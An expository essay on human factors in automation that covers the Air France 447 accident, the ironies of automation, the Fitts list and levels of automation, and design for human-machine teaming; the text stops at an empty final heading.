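In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995), twelve airline pilots flew simulated landing approaches by giving the autopilot an angle of descent. During one approach, an experimenter switched the autopilot to a mode that controls the rate of descent, and the aircraft sank quickly below its intended path. Ten of the pilots did not notice this until the aircraft was significantly off the path. The sample is small, but the pilots knew they were supposed to be monitoring the approach.

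### Air France 447

Flight 447 was an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. At about 2:00 UTC on 1 June 2009, the captain left the cockpit to rest. Two copilots remained, and the less experienced one was the pilot flying. The aircraft was on autopilot at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, with its nose about 2.5 degrees up. BEA used the flight recorders to reconstruct what followed.

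At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, soon followed by the automatic thrust control. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight computers also switched from "normal law", in which they prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. The pilot flying said that he had the controls. As the aircraft rolled right, he moved the stick left and raised the nose. A stall warning sounded briefly twice.

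At 2:10:16 the other copilot said they had lost the speeds. The pilot flying was making fast roll corrections, moving the stick almost from one limit to the other, and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The other copilot read out system messages in a disorganised way, noticed the climb and asked the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing past 37,000 feet.

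At about 2:10:36 the speed on the left display became correct again, after being wrong for 29 seconds. It showed 223 knots, because the climb had slowed the aircraft by about 50 knots. The stall warning began to sound continuously at 2:10:51. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The pilot flying selected full thrust and pulled the nose up. About 15 seconds later all three airspeed displays showed 185 knots. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

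At 2:11:37 the other copilot took control, and the pilot flying took it back almost immediately without saying so. The captain returned about five seconds later. Within seconds all the recorded speeds became invalid, and the stall warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, and its wings met the air at an angle of more than 40 degrees.

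At 2:12:02 both copilots said they had no valid displays. Around 15 seconds later the pilot flying pushed the nose down, which was the right response. The angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid again, and the stall warning came back on. The warning depended on valid measurements, so it had stopped when the stall was extreme and restarted when he began to correct it.

The crew never recovered from the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28 with its nose 16 degrees up, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

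### One record, two readings

The record supports a charge of pilot error. The aircraft was flying steadily when the autopilot disconnected, and the left speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on the unreliable-airspeed procedure in the 2008–2009 training season. The pilot flying nevertheless pulled the nose up, and did so again during a continuous stall warning. BEA lists inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to diagnose the stall among the causes. Other A330 and A340 crews had also lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise without crashing.

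The same record also supports criticism of the design. The automation returned control at night and in cloud, when neither it nor the crew had a reliable speed measurement, and the stall protection disappeared at the same moment. The crew then had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. That warning later became misleading because lowering the nose turned it on. BEA's 41 recommendations therefore cover cockpit design, simulators and training, among other things.

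French courts have reached opposite verdicts on Air France and Airbus over the 2009 Paris-Rio crash. A lower court acquitted both companies in 2023, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody could prove these had caused the crash, according to ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The prosecutors had themselves asked for the charges to be dropped, but Bir's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (2026) reports that they requested convictions in November 2025. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros.

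The appeal court held Airbus responsible for underestimating the sensor problem and failing to inform airlines properly, and Air France for failures in training and informing its crews. It did not rule out pilot error, but considered that nobody had prepared the pilots sufficiently for such a complex failure. Both companies plan to appeal, according to FinanzNachrichten's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026).

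The two readings concern different questions, whether a better crew would have prevented the accident and whether a better aircraft would have. The answer to both may well be yes. The second question is more useful to designers, because they can change a warning but cannot choose who will be on duty when it sounds.

Loss of vigilance explains little of this accident. The copilots had been discussing the weather and adjusting their route, and the pilot flying took over as soon as the autopilot disconnected. The evidence is stronger for lost situation awareness and poor skill in flying by hand at that altitude, neither of which would have been detected by a camera that checked whether the pilots were awake.

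### Monitoring and practice

In cars, where long stretches of supervision do make people sleepy, monitoring the driver has a better chance of helping. Cummings told Physics Today that cars which rely on a driver to intervene will need to detect whether the driver is paying enough attention to do so in time. Bainbridge mentions a similar proposal from 1981, that a computer should follow operators' eye movements to check that they were scanning their instruments properly.

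It is hard to choose what to measure. In the 2021 simulator studies, the supervising drivers were told to keep their hands on the wheel, so a sensor that checked only for hands could have passed a driver drifting towards sleep. A camera can detect closed eyes or a turned head, but people can look at something without taking it in, as the plant operators did with their written readings.

Brain sensors might come closer to measuring attention. The Duke Humans and Autonomy Lab's *Boredom and Driverless Cars* describes research into whether near-infrared sensing of the brain can reliably detect boredom. But a designer who expected brain signals to fall with fatigue would have misread the rise in oxygenated blood during the seven-hour drive. *Mind the road* (2025) describes an experiment in which people spent an hour driving manually and an hour in a partly automated simulated car. The researchers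 recorded eyelid closure, brain activity and heart rhythm to find which features best reveal a loss of vigilance, so the choice of signal was still an open question.

Even a perfect monitor could wake a driver but not supply the knowledge of the traffic that the driver would have gained by driving. At 108 km/h a car covers 30 metres every second, so a driver who needed five seconds to understand the scene would travel 150 metres in that time.

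Manual practice addresses the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or use simulators instead. Some pilots already disconnect the autopilot to keep their skills, according to Lee and Seppelt. The drawback of practicing on the real system is that the person takes over a task that the machine may do better, which is why Cummings objected to letting drone pilots land by hand.

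Simulators avoid that risk, but Air France 447 shows that completing an exercise doesn't guarantee that a crew can handle a real emergency. The families' lawyers argued that the crew had no training for such an emergency at high altitude. If so, their exercise was too different from the emergency they faced. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations must teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

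Training can also preserve the wrong skills. Lee and Seppelt report that 75 percent of the questions in a US Coast Guard examination for radar operators tested skills that new equipment had made unnecessary. The examination gave too little weight to understanding the automation and interpreting the movements of other ships.

### Support the operator or remove the operator

Many human-factors researchers conclude from Bainbridge's facts that designers should support the operator better, but an engineer can accept the same facts and conclude that the operator should be removed. If people cannot monitor, lose their skills and take over at the worst moment, a human supervisor may do little more than take the blame when the system fails.

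The case for supporting the supervisor depends on three conditions. First, failures that the machine cannot handle must still occur, and people must be able to resolve some of them. Second, better displays and practice must make the supervisor good enough to do so in the time available. Third, someone must keep paying for training that operators rarely use. Bainbridge expected people to stay involved partly because some tasks would cost too much to automate and partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. Neither reason implies that people do the work better, and public attitudes can change, as they have with driverless taxis.

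The case for removing the operator depends on what the machine does when it would otherwise hand over control. In the earlier test for removal, E > M + S, the facts Bainbridge describes reduce S, the accidents that only operators prevent, because a supervisor who cannot take over prevents few of them. They don't reduce M, the accidents that the machine's own faults cause. If Air France had removed the pilots from flight 447 and changed nothing else, nothing would have been controlling the aircraft after the autopilot disconnected.

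An autopilot built for that failure might have held the thrust and nose position steady until the speed readings returned. It would strengthen the case for removing the pilots, but it would also have given the pilots on board time to think. Engineers can build it because they now know about the failure. The disagreement is mainly about whether a person who rarely practises handles unforeseen failures better than a machine that wasn't designed for them.

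Cummings has sometimes sounded like an advocate of removing the human operator. Her interviewer at the Carnegie Council recalled asking her, years earlier, whether she would ride in a self-driving car. She had answered, "Only when you remove the steering wheel." By 2021 she was more cautious and said she would not get into one soon. Both answers reflect the same concern, since a car without a steering wheel has to cope without handing control to its passenger, and she did not believe cars could do that yet.

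Bainbridge offered a way to decide whether a person or a machine should handle a failure, based on how much time there is to respond. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If the process can safely wait for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. Where engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. A car that relies on a supervising driver to take over within a few seconds fails this test. Its makers should either keep the driver driving, with automatic braking as a backup, or give the car a way to reach safety by itself.

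## Dividing tasks between people and machines

Function allocation is the design decision about which tasks go to the person and which to the machine. Research on it began with a 1951 report on air traffic control by ten American psychologists. They asked which tasks people do better and which machines do better, and did not try to remove the operator or leave the operator whatever engineers had failed to automate. They recommended that machines check people, much as automatic braking stands by while a driver drives.

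### Fitts's list

Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, edited *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), which contains the comparison of people and machines now known as the Fitts list. The report judged people better than the machines of the day at detecting very faint lights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from years of experience, reasoning inductively (from cases to a general rule) and exercising judgement. It judged machines better at responding quickly and with force, doing repetitive work reliably, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once.

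The evidence for these statements varied. The group had measurements for speed. Pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented in the air took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft after they were shown the instrument panel. For pattern recognition, the group pointed out that people know their own car in any light, from any angle and under any amount of dust. Other claims were informed opinion. For example, automatic telephone exchanges had failed completely when disasters overloaded them, and the group thought human switchboard operators would have put some calls through, but doubted that this held generally.

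The psychologists also considered letting automatic equipment control the traffic while people monitored it. Three decades before Bainbridge described the ironies of automation, they called monitoring one of the worst kinds of work for keeping somebody alert. They argued that machines should monitor people instead. For example, equipment could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

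That warning is not among the list's eleven statements, so engineers who knew only the list could easily miss it. The wording has also changed. The table that Cummings prints as Fitts's list compares people and machines on eight attributes, such as speed and memory, and differs from the 1951 text.

Fitts's group limited the list to comparisons with "present-day machines", and its account of what people do better is now badly dated. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list but accept that not all of it still holds. By then, computers were about a billion times faster, and machine learning had given them a form of inductive reasoning that no machine had in 1951. Computers also recognised faces better than people did in some conditions. De Winter and Dodou still expected people to perceive patterns and improvise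 in highly automated systems. That expectation is less certain now that driverless taxis interpret busy junctions well enough to crash far less often than human drivers.

The machines' side of the list is still mostly accurate, because people have not become faster or better at arithmetic. Tasks therefore tend to move from the people's side to the machines' side. Assigning each task to whichever does it better was meant to keep the operator, but it gradually removes the operator as machines improve.

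Fitts saw a version of this problem himself. In 1962 he wrote that once researchers understand how a person performs a function, they should be able to build a machine that does it as well or better. He also called his list "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou reply that Fitts listed as human strengths exactly those abilities that nobody could describe in mechanical terms. Machine learning weakens this reply, because engineers can now train a system to recognise a face without first describing how people do it.

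### Ten levels of automation

The list gives each task entirely to one side, but a person and a computer can also share a task. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Nobody could yet build an undersea robot that worked alone, so the practical question was how much a computer could help the operator. Their answer included a ten-level scale of how much the computer does. The table paraphrases the version that Cummings reproduces.

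| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
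| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

Suppose that an airliner is flying at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute, towards a line of thunderstorms 120 miles ahead. The crew has 15 minutes to change course. (A real crew would also need the controller's permission, which can wait for a moment.)

At level 3, the computer displays two routes, one north of the storm and one south, with the delay and fuel for each. The pilot compares them, picks one and enters it. The pilot has to think about the storm, but probably considers only the two routes on the screen.

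At level 5, the computer proposes the northern route and flies it if the pilot presses "accept". The pilot now checks one route instead of comparing two. If the pilot is busy and doesn't respond, the aircraft keeps flying towards the storm.

At level 6, the display shows that the aircraft will turn north in 30 seconds. The screen may look almost the same as at level 5, but the aircraft will now turn if the pilot does nothing. A pilot who needs 20 seconds to finish a radio call has 10 seconds left to judge the route.

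At level 10, the aircraft turns automatically and the pilot can't intervene, even if the crew of an aircraft ahead has just reported severe turbulence on the northern route.

The steps between the numbered levels are unequal. Moving from level 2 to level 3 shortens a list, whereas moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the pilot isn't paying attention. That matters a great deal because pilots' attention does lapse. Level 6 protects a distracted crew if the computer is right but puts them at risk if it is wrong.

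### Levels for each stage of a task

A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into four functions and lets the designer choose a level for each.

In the storm example, gathering information means collecting radar images and reports from other aircraft. Analysing it means predicting where the storm will be in 15 minutes. Deciding means choosing the route, and acting means flying it. Pilots of two partly automated aircraft can do very different work. One airline could automate the radar, the prediction and the steering almost completely and still leave the choice of route to the pilot at level 3. Another could have its pilots study the weather themselves but let a computer pick the route.

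Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each choice mainly by its effect on the operator: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Designers would then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a bad decision could do. This is a considerable advance on asking whether a person or a machine does a task better, because it includes how the choice affects the operator.

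Leaving the decision to the pilot doesn't guarantee that the pilot makes it independently. Lee and Seppelt describe a flight-planning system that could lead pilots into very poor decisions because it treated the weather forecast as fact. If the screen shows the storm staying south of the northern route, a sensible pilot will take that route. The pilot has authority at the decision stage, but the system's output at the analysis stage has already largely determined the choice.

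The division can also change during a flight. The system might offer options at level 3 in quiet cruise and switch to level 6 when the crew is busy. This requires the designer to measure workload reliably and the crew to know which level is active. The history of the field in *Human-automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) includes the origins of such adaptive automation and methods for classifying an operator's state. De Winter and Dodou mention a system that delays messages to a driver according to the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road, but they doubt that its calculations would hold outside the laboratory.

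### Comparable or complementary

Nehemiah Jordan objected in 1963 to the comparison itself. According to de Winter and Dodou, he accepted that the facts in the lists were correct, but he argued that people and machines are complementary rather than comparable. A comparison has to describe both in the same terms, such as speed, memory capacity and error rate. Engineers use these terms to describe machines, and once they have described a person that way, they can usually design a machine that scores higher. Jordan concluded that to the extent a person becomes comparable to a machine, "we do not really need him any more". He had explained how Fitts's list could lead engineers to design the human out half a century before Cummings complained about it.

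In the storm example, it is more useful to ask what the pilot can add to the computer's route than which of them plans routes better. The computer is probably the better planner, because it can check thousands of routes, but the pilot could still improve the one it finds. The pilot may know that a passenger is ill and needs a hospital, or have heard the turbulence report on the radio.

Statler, who managed NASA's research on human factors in space exploration, went further in *Voyage to Mars*. He wanted designers to treat crew and machines as one system from the start. In his view, allocating tasks between them then becomes "a meaningless concept", because the designer is thinking about tasks that crew and machines do together. He compared this with a flight crew, whose members can each be proficient and still make a poor team.

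Statler overstates the point. Two pilots who work well together still need to know which of them is flying, and an engineer still has to decide whether the software or the pilot moves the controls. But Jordan's objection does show why a list of relative strengths is not enough. A table that scores the pilot and the computer separately omits any advantage that depends on combining the pilot's knowledge with the computer's information.

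### The work that automation creates

Sidney Dekker and David Woods, two safety researchers, argued in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002) that automation changes the work and gives people new strengths and weaknesses, often ones the designer did not expect. The first half of the title stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". They rejected another assumption that seems to underlie function allocation, the "substitution myth" that a machine can take over a task and leave the rest of the work as it was.

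At level 6, the computer has taken over finding a route round the storm. The pilot now has work that did not exist when the crew planned the route by hand:

- noticing the announcement and interrupting whatever else is going on
- remembering that silence means consent, and how long the veto lasts
- working out why the computer picked this route, and how old its weather data are
- checking the route against facts the computer may lack, such as the turbulence report
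- deciding on a veto before the time runs out, and having another route ready if the veto leaves the aircraft heading for the storm
- getting the controller's permission before the turn begins
- confirming afterwards that the aircraft is following the new route and that the fuel still suffices.

Several of these tasks fall within the same 30 seconds, and the controller may not answer in time. Level 6 may therefore reduce the pilot's average workload while making the half-minute before the turn the busiest of the hour. A designer who counted only the route planning that the pilot no longer does would miss this peak and conclude that the workload had fallen.

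The cockpit of the F-18, which Cummings flew, is a real example of technology adding work. Statler counted 675 acronyms and 177 symbols that its three screens could show, as well as 73 threat, warning and caution indicators. Designers had put in computer displays because separate instruments no longer fitted. Each extra piece of data needed another control to call it up, so pilots had to remember where the data were and which switches to press, sometimes by touch and under great stress. Statler adds that separate departments that seldom talked to each other had traditionally designed the displays and the flight controls.

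The new work that automation creates for people does not always cancel its benefit. A thermostat creates hardly any, so it is nearly accurate to say that it substitutes for a person. That description becomes less accurate the more often a person has to check, correct or finish what the machine does. Dekker and Woods wanted developers to stop asking who does what and ask instead how to make automation a good team player. A designer can also keep asking who does what, but add the new tasks to the list before deciding.

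### A rule or a vocabulary

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, criticised scales of this kind in its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. The board found them unhelpful for design because they focus attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and operator work together. It recommended that the department stop debating definitions of levels. Cummings cites the report for the related criticism that the scales focus on dividing roles and neglect collaboration.

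The storm example supports the board's view. A designer cannot work out from "level 6" whether the operator should have 10 seconds or two minutes to veto, what the screen should show during that time, or what the aircraft should do after a veto. Those choices probably affect safety more than the difference between levels 6 and 7.

Sheridan answered that nobody had intended the scales as design rules. He wrote in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected, and he similarly warned against treating Fitts's list as "a kind of gospel". This is a fair defence of the scale's inventors, but it doesn't solve the problem of how engineers use the scale. Numbering the levels encourages engineers to treat one of them as a target, as Cummings's students did with level five.

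Cummings nevertheless defended the levels in 2014, writing that they had helped engineers think about the range of possible designs and had given them a language for discussing competing philosophies. The four storm cases support her second point, since it is hard to discuss the difference between approving a turn and failing to veto one without such terms. Engineers can use the terms without believing that a higher level is better.

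De Winter and Dodou defend Fitts's list as a scientific theory that predicts which tasks engineers will automate. They judge it by six criteria, including simplicity, plausibility and fit with the facts. As the list predicts, machines mostly take over routine work while people keep diagnosis and planning. More elaborate methods tend to cover only narrow cases. Theories of complementarity do not help engineers decide whether to automate a particular task, which also makes the theories hard to test.

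The last point is serious, because an engineer with a deadline has to decide something. But de Winter and Dodou say explicitly that they read the list as meant to explain past decisions, not to guide new ones. Jordan, and Dekker and Woods, objected to it mainly as a guide. A theory can correctly predict that engineers will automate whatever machines do well, even if that habit leaves the operator with a bad job.

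### What happens when the automation fails

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber tested whether the level of automation affects performance. Thirty people worked on a simulated control task at various levels, and the automation failed several times. People benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, as long as the automation worked, but they recovered less well from a failure if it had been acting for them.

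One of their results raises doubts about level 3 and the levels next to it. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone, so sharing a task evidently does not always improve performance.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments. They ranked designs by degree of automation, which rises when the machine works at a higher level or takes on a later stage of the task. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, though the effect on workload was less clear. When the automation failed, however, performance and situation awareness were worse at higher degrees of automation.

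The harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In the aircraft, this is the difference between a screen that predicts the storm's path and a computer that picks the route. This is an argument for automating the first two stages heavily and the third cautiously, but it is not conclusive, because Endsley and Kaber found lower workload and better situation awareness when the computer selected among the options.

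It is also uncertain whether the trade-off holds for professionals in realistic work. Jamieson and Skraaning tested for it with nuclear plant operators in a simulator and did not find it (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested performance after a failure. The evidence is limited both for treating the trade-off as a general law (eighteen experiments) and for rejecting it (one simulator study).

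Even if the trade-off is real, it does not tell a designer which level to choose. That depends on how often the automation fails and what a failure costs. Let p be the share of storms that the computer misjudges, G the gain from more automation each time it is right, and L the extra loss each time it is wrong. More automation pays if

(1 − p) · G > p · L

Suppose level 6 saves $100 of fuel per storm compared with level 3, but each storm the computer misjudges costs $200,000 more on average at level 6, because pilots catch fewer of the computer's mistakes. Level 6 is then worthwhile only if the computer misjudges fewer than about one storm in 2,000.

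L would be hard to measure in a laboratory for failures that rare. Experimenters have each participant for only a few hours and need the automation to fail in that time, so participants learn to expect trouble. A pilot who has watched the computer handle 1,999 storms correctly has learned not to expect it, and may fail to respond within the 30 seconds.

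## What human-machine teaming requires

Dekker and Woods wanted developers to make automation a good team player. That advice means little unless some combinations of person and machine don't count as teams, but writers on the subject often apply the word to almost any combination. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey of the field, define teaming as a partnership that pursues a shared objective "through interaction and communication". This definition is so broad that a householder and a thermostat nearly meet it. Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024), in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, describe military teams in which people make the high-level decisions and autonomous systems are "responsible for performing assigned tasks". Performing assigned tasks is just following orders, though they also want people and systems to share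 some decisions.

### What counts as a team

A stricter definition of teaming is that person and machine are interdependent partners, each able to observe, predict and direct the other while they work. A cruise controller that only follows commands is not a teammate, because it holds the chosen speed whatever the driver is trying to achieve. A driver who only watches a lane-keeping system isn't a teammate either, because nothing the driver sees or knows affects the car until something goes wrong.

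*Human-AI Teaming* (2021), a National Academies study for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, makes a similar distinction. Its chapter *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* argues that a soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but that these are not members of a team. The study also says that several people who each report to an officer and receive separate orders are not a team.

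A team can still have a leader. In the example of the airliner and the storm, the computer at level 5 proposes a route and waits for approval, so the pilot has authority over the route. This arrangement alone doesn't make the computer a teammate. It would come closer if the pilot could tell it that a passenger needed a hospital, and the computer then worked out a new route and showed what had changed. The pilot's knowledge would then affect the computer's plan, which would in turn affect what the pilot did next.

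Some researchers see a difference in kind here. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons et al., 2021) compares an autopilot with an autonomous wingman, an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a human pilot. People entrust their safety to a sophisticated machine in both cases, but they accept the autopilot without worry, while the wingman makes them uncertain and afraid.

### From symbiosis to joint cognitive systems

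The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described this kind of partnership in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), long before engineers spoke of teaming. His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot survive without each other. He contrasted symbiosis with two existing arrangements. In one, a machine extends a person's arm or eye, and the person supplies all the direction. In the other, engineers try to build a fully automatic system, fall short, and leave people to do whatever they could not automate. Bainbridge analysed this leftover work in 1983.

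Licklider judged what a computer could add from a record of his own working hours in 1957. He spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time preparing to think, for example by finding information or plotting graphs. Once, he spent several hours converting six sets of measurements to a common form, then needed a few seconds to see what they meant. He admitted that one person was an inadequate sample, but he concluded from the record that people should set the goals, ask the questions and judge the results, while the computer did the routine work in between. People would also handle very improbable situations, which he thought were too numerous in total to neglect.

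Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions, and he guessed that people might have 15 years to use symbiosis before then, though it could be 10 or 500. One can therefore accept his case for partnership and still expect, as many engineers do, that machines will eventually replace the operator.

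In 1983 Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed that designers treat person and machine as a single "joint cognitive system" and ask how well the whole system stays in control. In the cruise-control example, this puts the driver inside the system boundary, so a controller that cancels the driver's press of the accelerator has a design fault.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two properties that designers have to include from the start. Users must be able to see what the machine is doing and what it will do next, and they must be able to redirect it easily when they see a need.

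### Ten challenges in five groups

Two years later, in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) drew up a longer list based on what people do for one another when they work together. Their ten challenges fit into five groups: shared goals, mutual predictability, the ability to be directed, visible status and intentions, and managed attention. One illustration is an imaginary robot that searches a collapsed building for survivors while its operator communicates with it by radio from outside.

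People who work together have a largely unspoken agreement, which Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact. They commit to a common goal, give up some short-term aims for it, and signal if they are about to drop out. A driver rushing somebody to hospital, for example, may switch on the hazard lights to warn others not to expect normal driving. To share the team's goals, the robot would have to report when it can no longer continue and adapt when the plan changes. If firefighters hear tapping on the second floor, the robot and its operator have to rework the search together, and a robot that can only complete its original plan would get in the way.

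The operator and the machine must be able to predict each other, so each needs a usable model of the other. Making the machine clever can conflict with this, because a robot that keeps adjusting its behaviour to suit the operator may be harder to predict, and the operator may become reluctant to adjust in return. Klein and colleagues note that people readily hand tasks to simple mechanisms whose workings they can see, but are slower to trust complex ones.

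The operator must also be able to direct the robot as conditions change. One way is to set a policy, a rule that limits the robot's behaviour without changing its code, such as "do not climb stairs unless the operator agrees". The operator can loosen the rule where the robot has proved competent and tighten it where the robot performs badly.

A machine should make its status and intentions visible to the people working with it. Without this information, pilots using highly automated flight computers were left wondering what the computer was doing, why, and what it would do next. Klein and colleagues disagree with advisers who tell developers to make automation barely noticeable, because people can't coordinate with a machine whose plans they can't see. The machine should also read signals from people, such as a long pause before a reply, but few machines could do this in 2004.

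Showing information does not guarantee that anyone notices it. During an Army exercise, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether a member of his staff had seen it, so he called to check, which was an aide's job. Bainbridge warned that automation can also hide a developing fault. For example, an autopilot can silently compensate for ice on a wing until the autopilot nears its limit. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but this tends to either interrupt constantly or warn too late.

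The last example shows that the requirements can conflict. Every signal that makes the robot more predictable also takes some of the operator's time, so all members of a team have to limit the time and effort that coordination takes.

Klein and colleagues wrote that no automation of the time or "on the horizon" could enter fully into a Basic Compact as people do. The best they could imagine was a teammate like a young child or a novice, which would take instructions too literally and anticipate badly. Language models have since made it much easier for a machine to discuss a plan, but keeping to the plan and reporting honestly when it fails are separate abilities.

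### Coactive design

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) criticizes models of teamwork because they tend to list qualities, such as clear roles and effective communication, that offer developers little practical help. It proposes a method for turning the idea of teamwork into specific design requirements.

The method depends on a distinction between hard and soft interdependence. Interdependence is hard when one party cannot do the task without the other, as when a robot that cannot open a door needs somebody to open it. Soft interdependence covers help that isn't necessary but makes the work quicker or more reliable, such as a warning to watch a step or a message that one is running late. Johnson and colleagues had the impression that good and great teams differ mostly in how well they handle soft interdependence.

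Help also creates new needs. A blind person gains a way of getting around from a guide dog, but now needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Designers therefore have to repeat the analysis each time they add a feature. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Break the task into subtasks and list what each one requires, such as sensing, knowledge or strength.
2. For each subtask, rate how well each member of the team could do it: reliably, unreliably, only in part, or not at all.
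3. Rate how the other members could help: by supplying something essential, by making success more likely, by saving time, or not at all.
4. Choose which of these combinations to support, and work out what each side must be able to observe, predict and direct.

Here is a small table of this kind for the search robot.

| Subtask | Who does it, and how well | How the other can help | What the design must provide |
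|---|---|---|---|
| Stay upright on loose rubble | Robot, fairly reliably | Operator cannot, because the radio link is too slow | Balance that works without help |
| Judge whether an obstacle is passable | Robot, unreliably | Operator can judge from a picture | Robot stops and asks, operator sees the obstacle, and the answer changes the route |
| Steer through a narrow gap | Operator, unreliably, because the camera doesn't show the robot's sides | Robot can measure the clearance | Operator sees the clearance and knows when the robot will stop itself |
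| Tell a survivor from a warm pipe | Operator, fairly reliably | Robot can find warm objects and look from another angle | Operator can ask for another view |
| Record which rooms it has searched | Robot, unreliably, because its estimate of its position drifts | Operator can notice that a doorway is not where the map puts it | Operator sees the map over the live picture, can correct it, and knows which rooms the robot will skip |

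The obstacle row is based on a system that the roboticist Terrence Fong described in 2001. When his robot was uncertain about an obstacle, it sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a handheld computer. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

The final row contains a requirement that function allocation would probably miss. Keeping a record of searched rooms is repetitive and depends on memory, so a designer who follows Fitts's list gives the job to the robot. But if the robot's estimate of its position is wrong by three metres in a corridor where the rooms are three metres wide, it searches one room, marks the room next door as finished and never enters the room it marked. An operator who sees only a list of finished rooms can't detect the mistake, but one who sees the map drawn over the camera picture can notice that the doorways don't line up and drag the map back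 into place. The robot should then withdraw the marks it has made since the map was last right.

A careful engineer could think of that display without a table, and Johnson and colleagues concede the same about their own designs. The method adds the routine of asking how the other party could help, even when a subtask seems to belong obviously to the human or the machine.

They used it in a 2013 contest held by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, in which 26 teams remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose, attach it to a tap and turn on a valve. The team first tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful sequence of movements and replaying it. The replay often failed. The robot could not check its own grasp, and the replay gave the operator no chance to check it. Next the team let the operator preview each movement and step through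 the sequence, but the operator still had to start again after a failure. In the version that worked, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a movement.

During the contest's five hose runs, the team used 50 of these sequences, half of them without intervention. Eight failed, and the operator and robot recovered each time. The team won with 52 points out of 60, ahead of the runner-up's 39. The victory is weak evidence for the method, because the teams also differed in software and skill, and the winners wrote the account. The eight recoveries are more informative, because a fully automatic sequence would have given the team no chance to recover.

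The result also required a great deal of human attention. In an average run, the operator paused the sequences nine times to check them and corrected seven movements, all for one robot. A remote worker responsible for 40 driverless cars, as in the imaginary fleet described earlier, could not give each car that much attention. Johnson and colleagues say they did not directly address how much effort coordination takes, although their table can help designers focus their work where help matters most.

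### The National Academies study

The 2021 National Academies committee applied these ideas to military AI. Mica Endsley, whose experiment with Kaber tested levels of automation, chaired it, and Cummings was one of its 11 members, so its conclusions are not independent support for Cummings's. The committee reasoned that AI would remain inadequate on its own in many complex and new situations for the foreseeable future, and that 30 years of research had shown that people monitor complex automation poorly. It therefore wanted teams that use the abilities of both people and AI.

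Even if those premises hold, a team of people and AI will, in the committee's judgement, outperform either alone only if the people can understand and predict what the AI does, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its output, and control it in time. A supervisor who faces a sudden handover often fails to understand and predict what the AI does, and to control it in time.

The committee found no computational model of human-machine teams and no measure of which of their characteristics matter most. The evidence also came mainly from laboratories. Chen and colleagues summarise an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems, most of which were laboratory studies with limited relevance to real work. In 2025 they were still calling for standard test environments and shared benchmarks.

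### Tools or teammates

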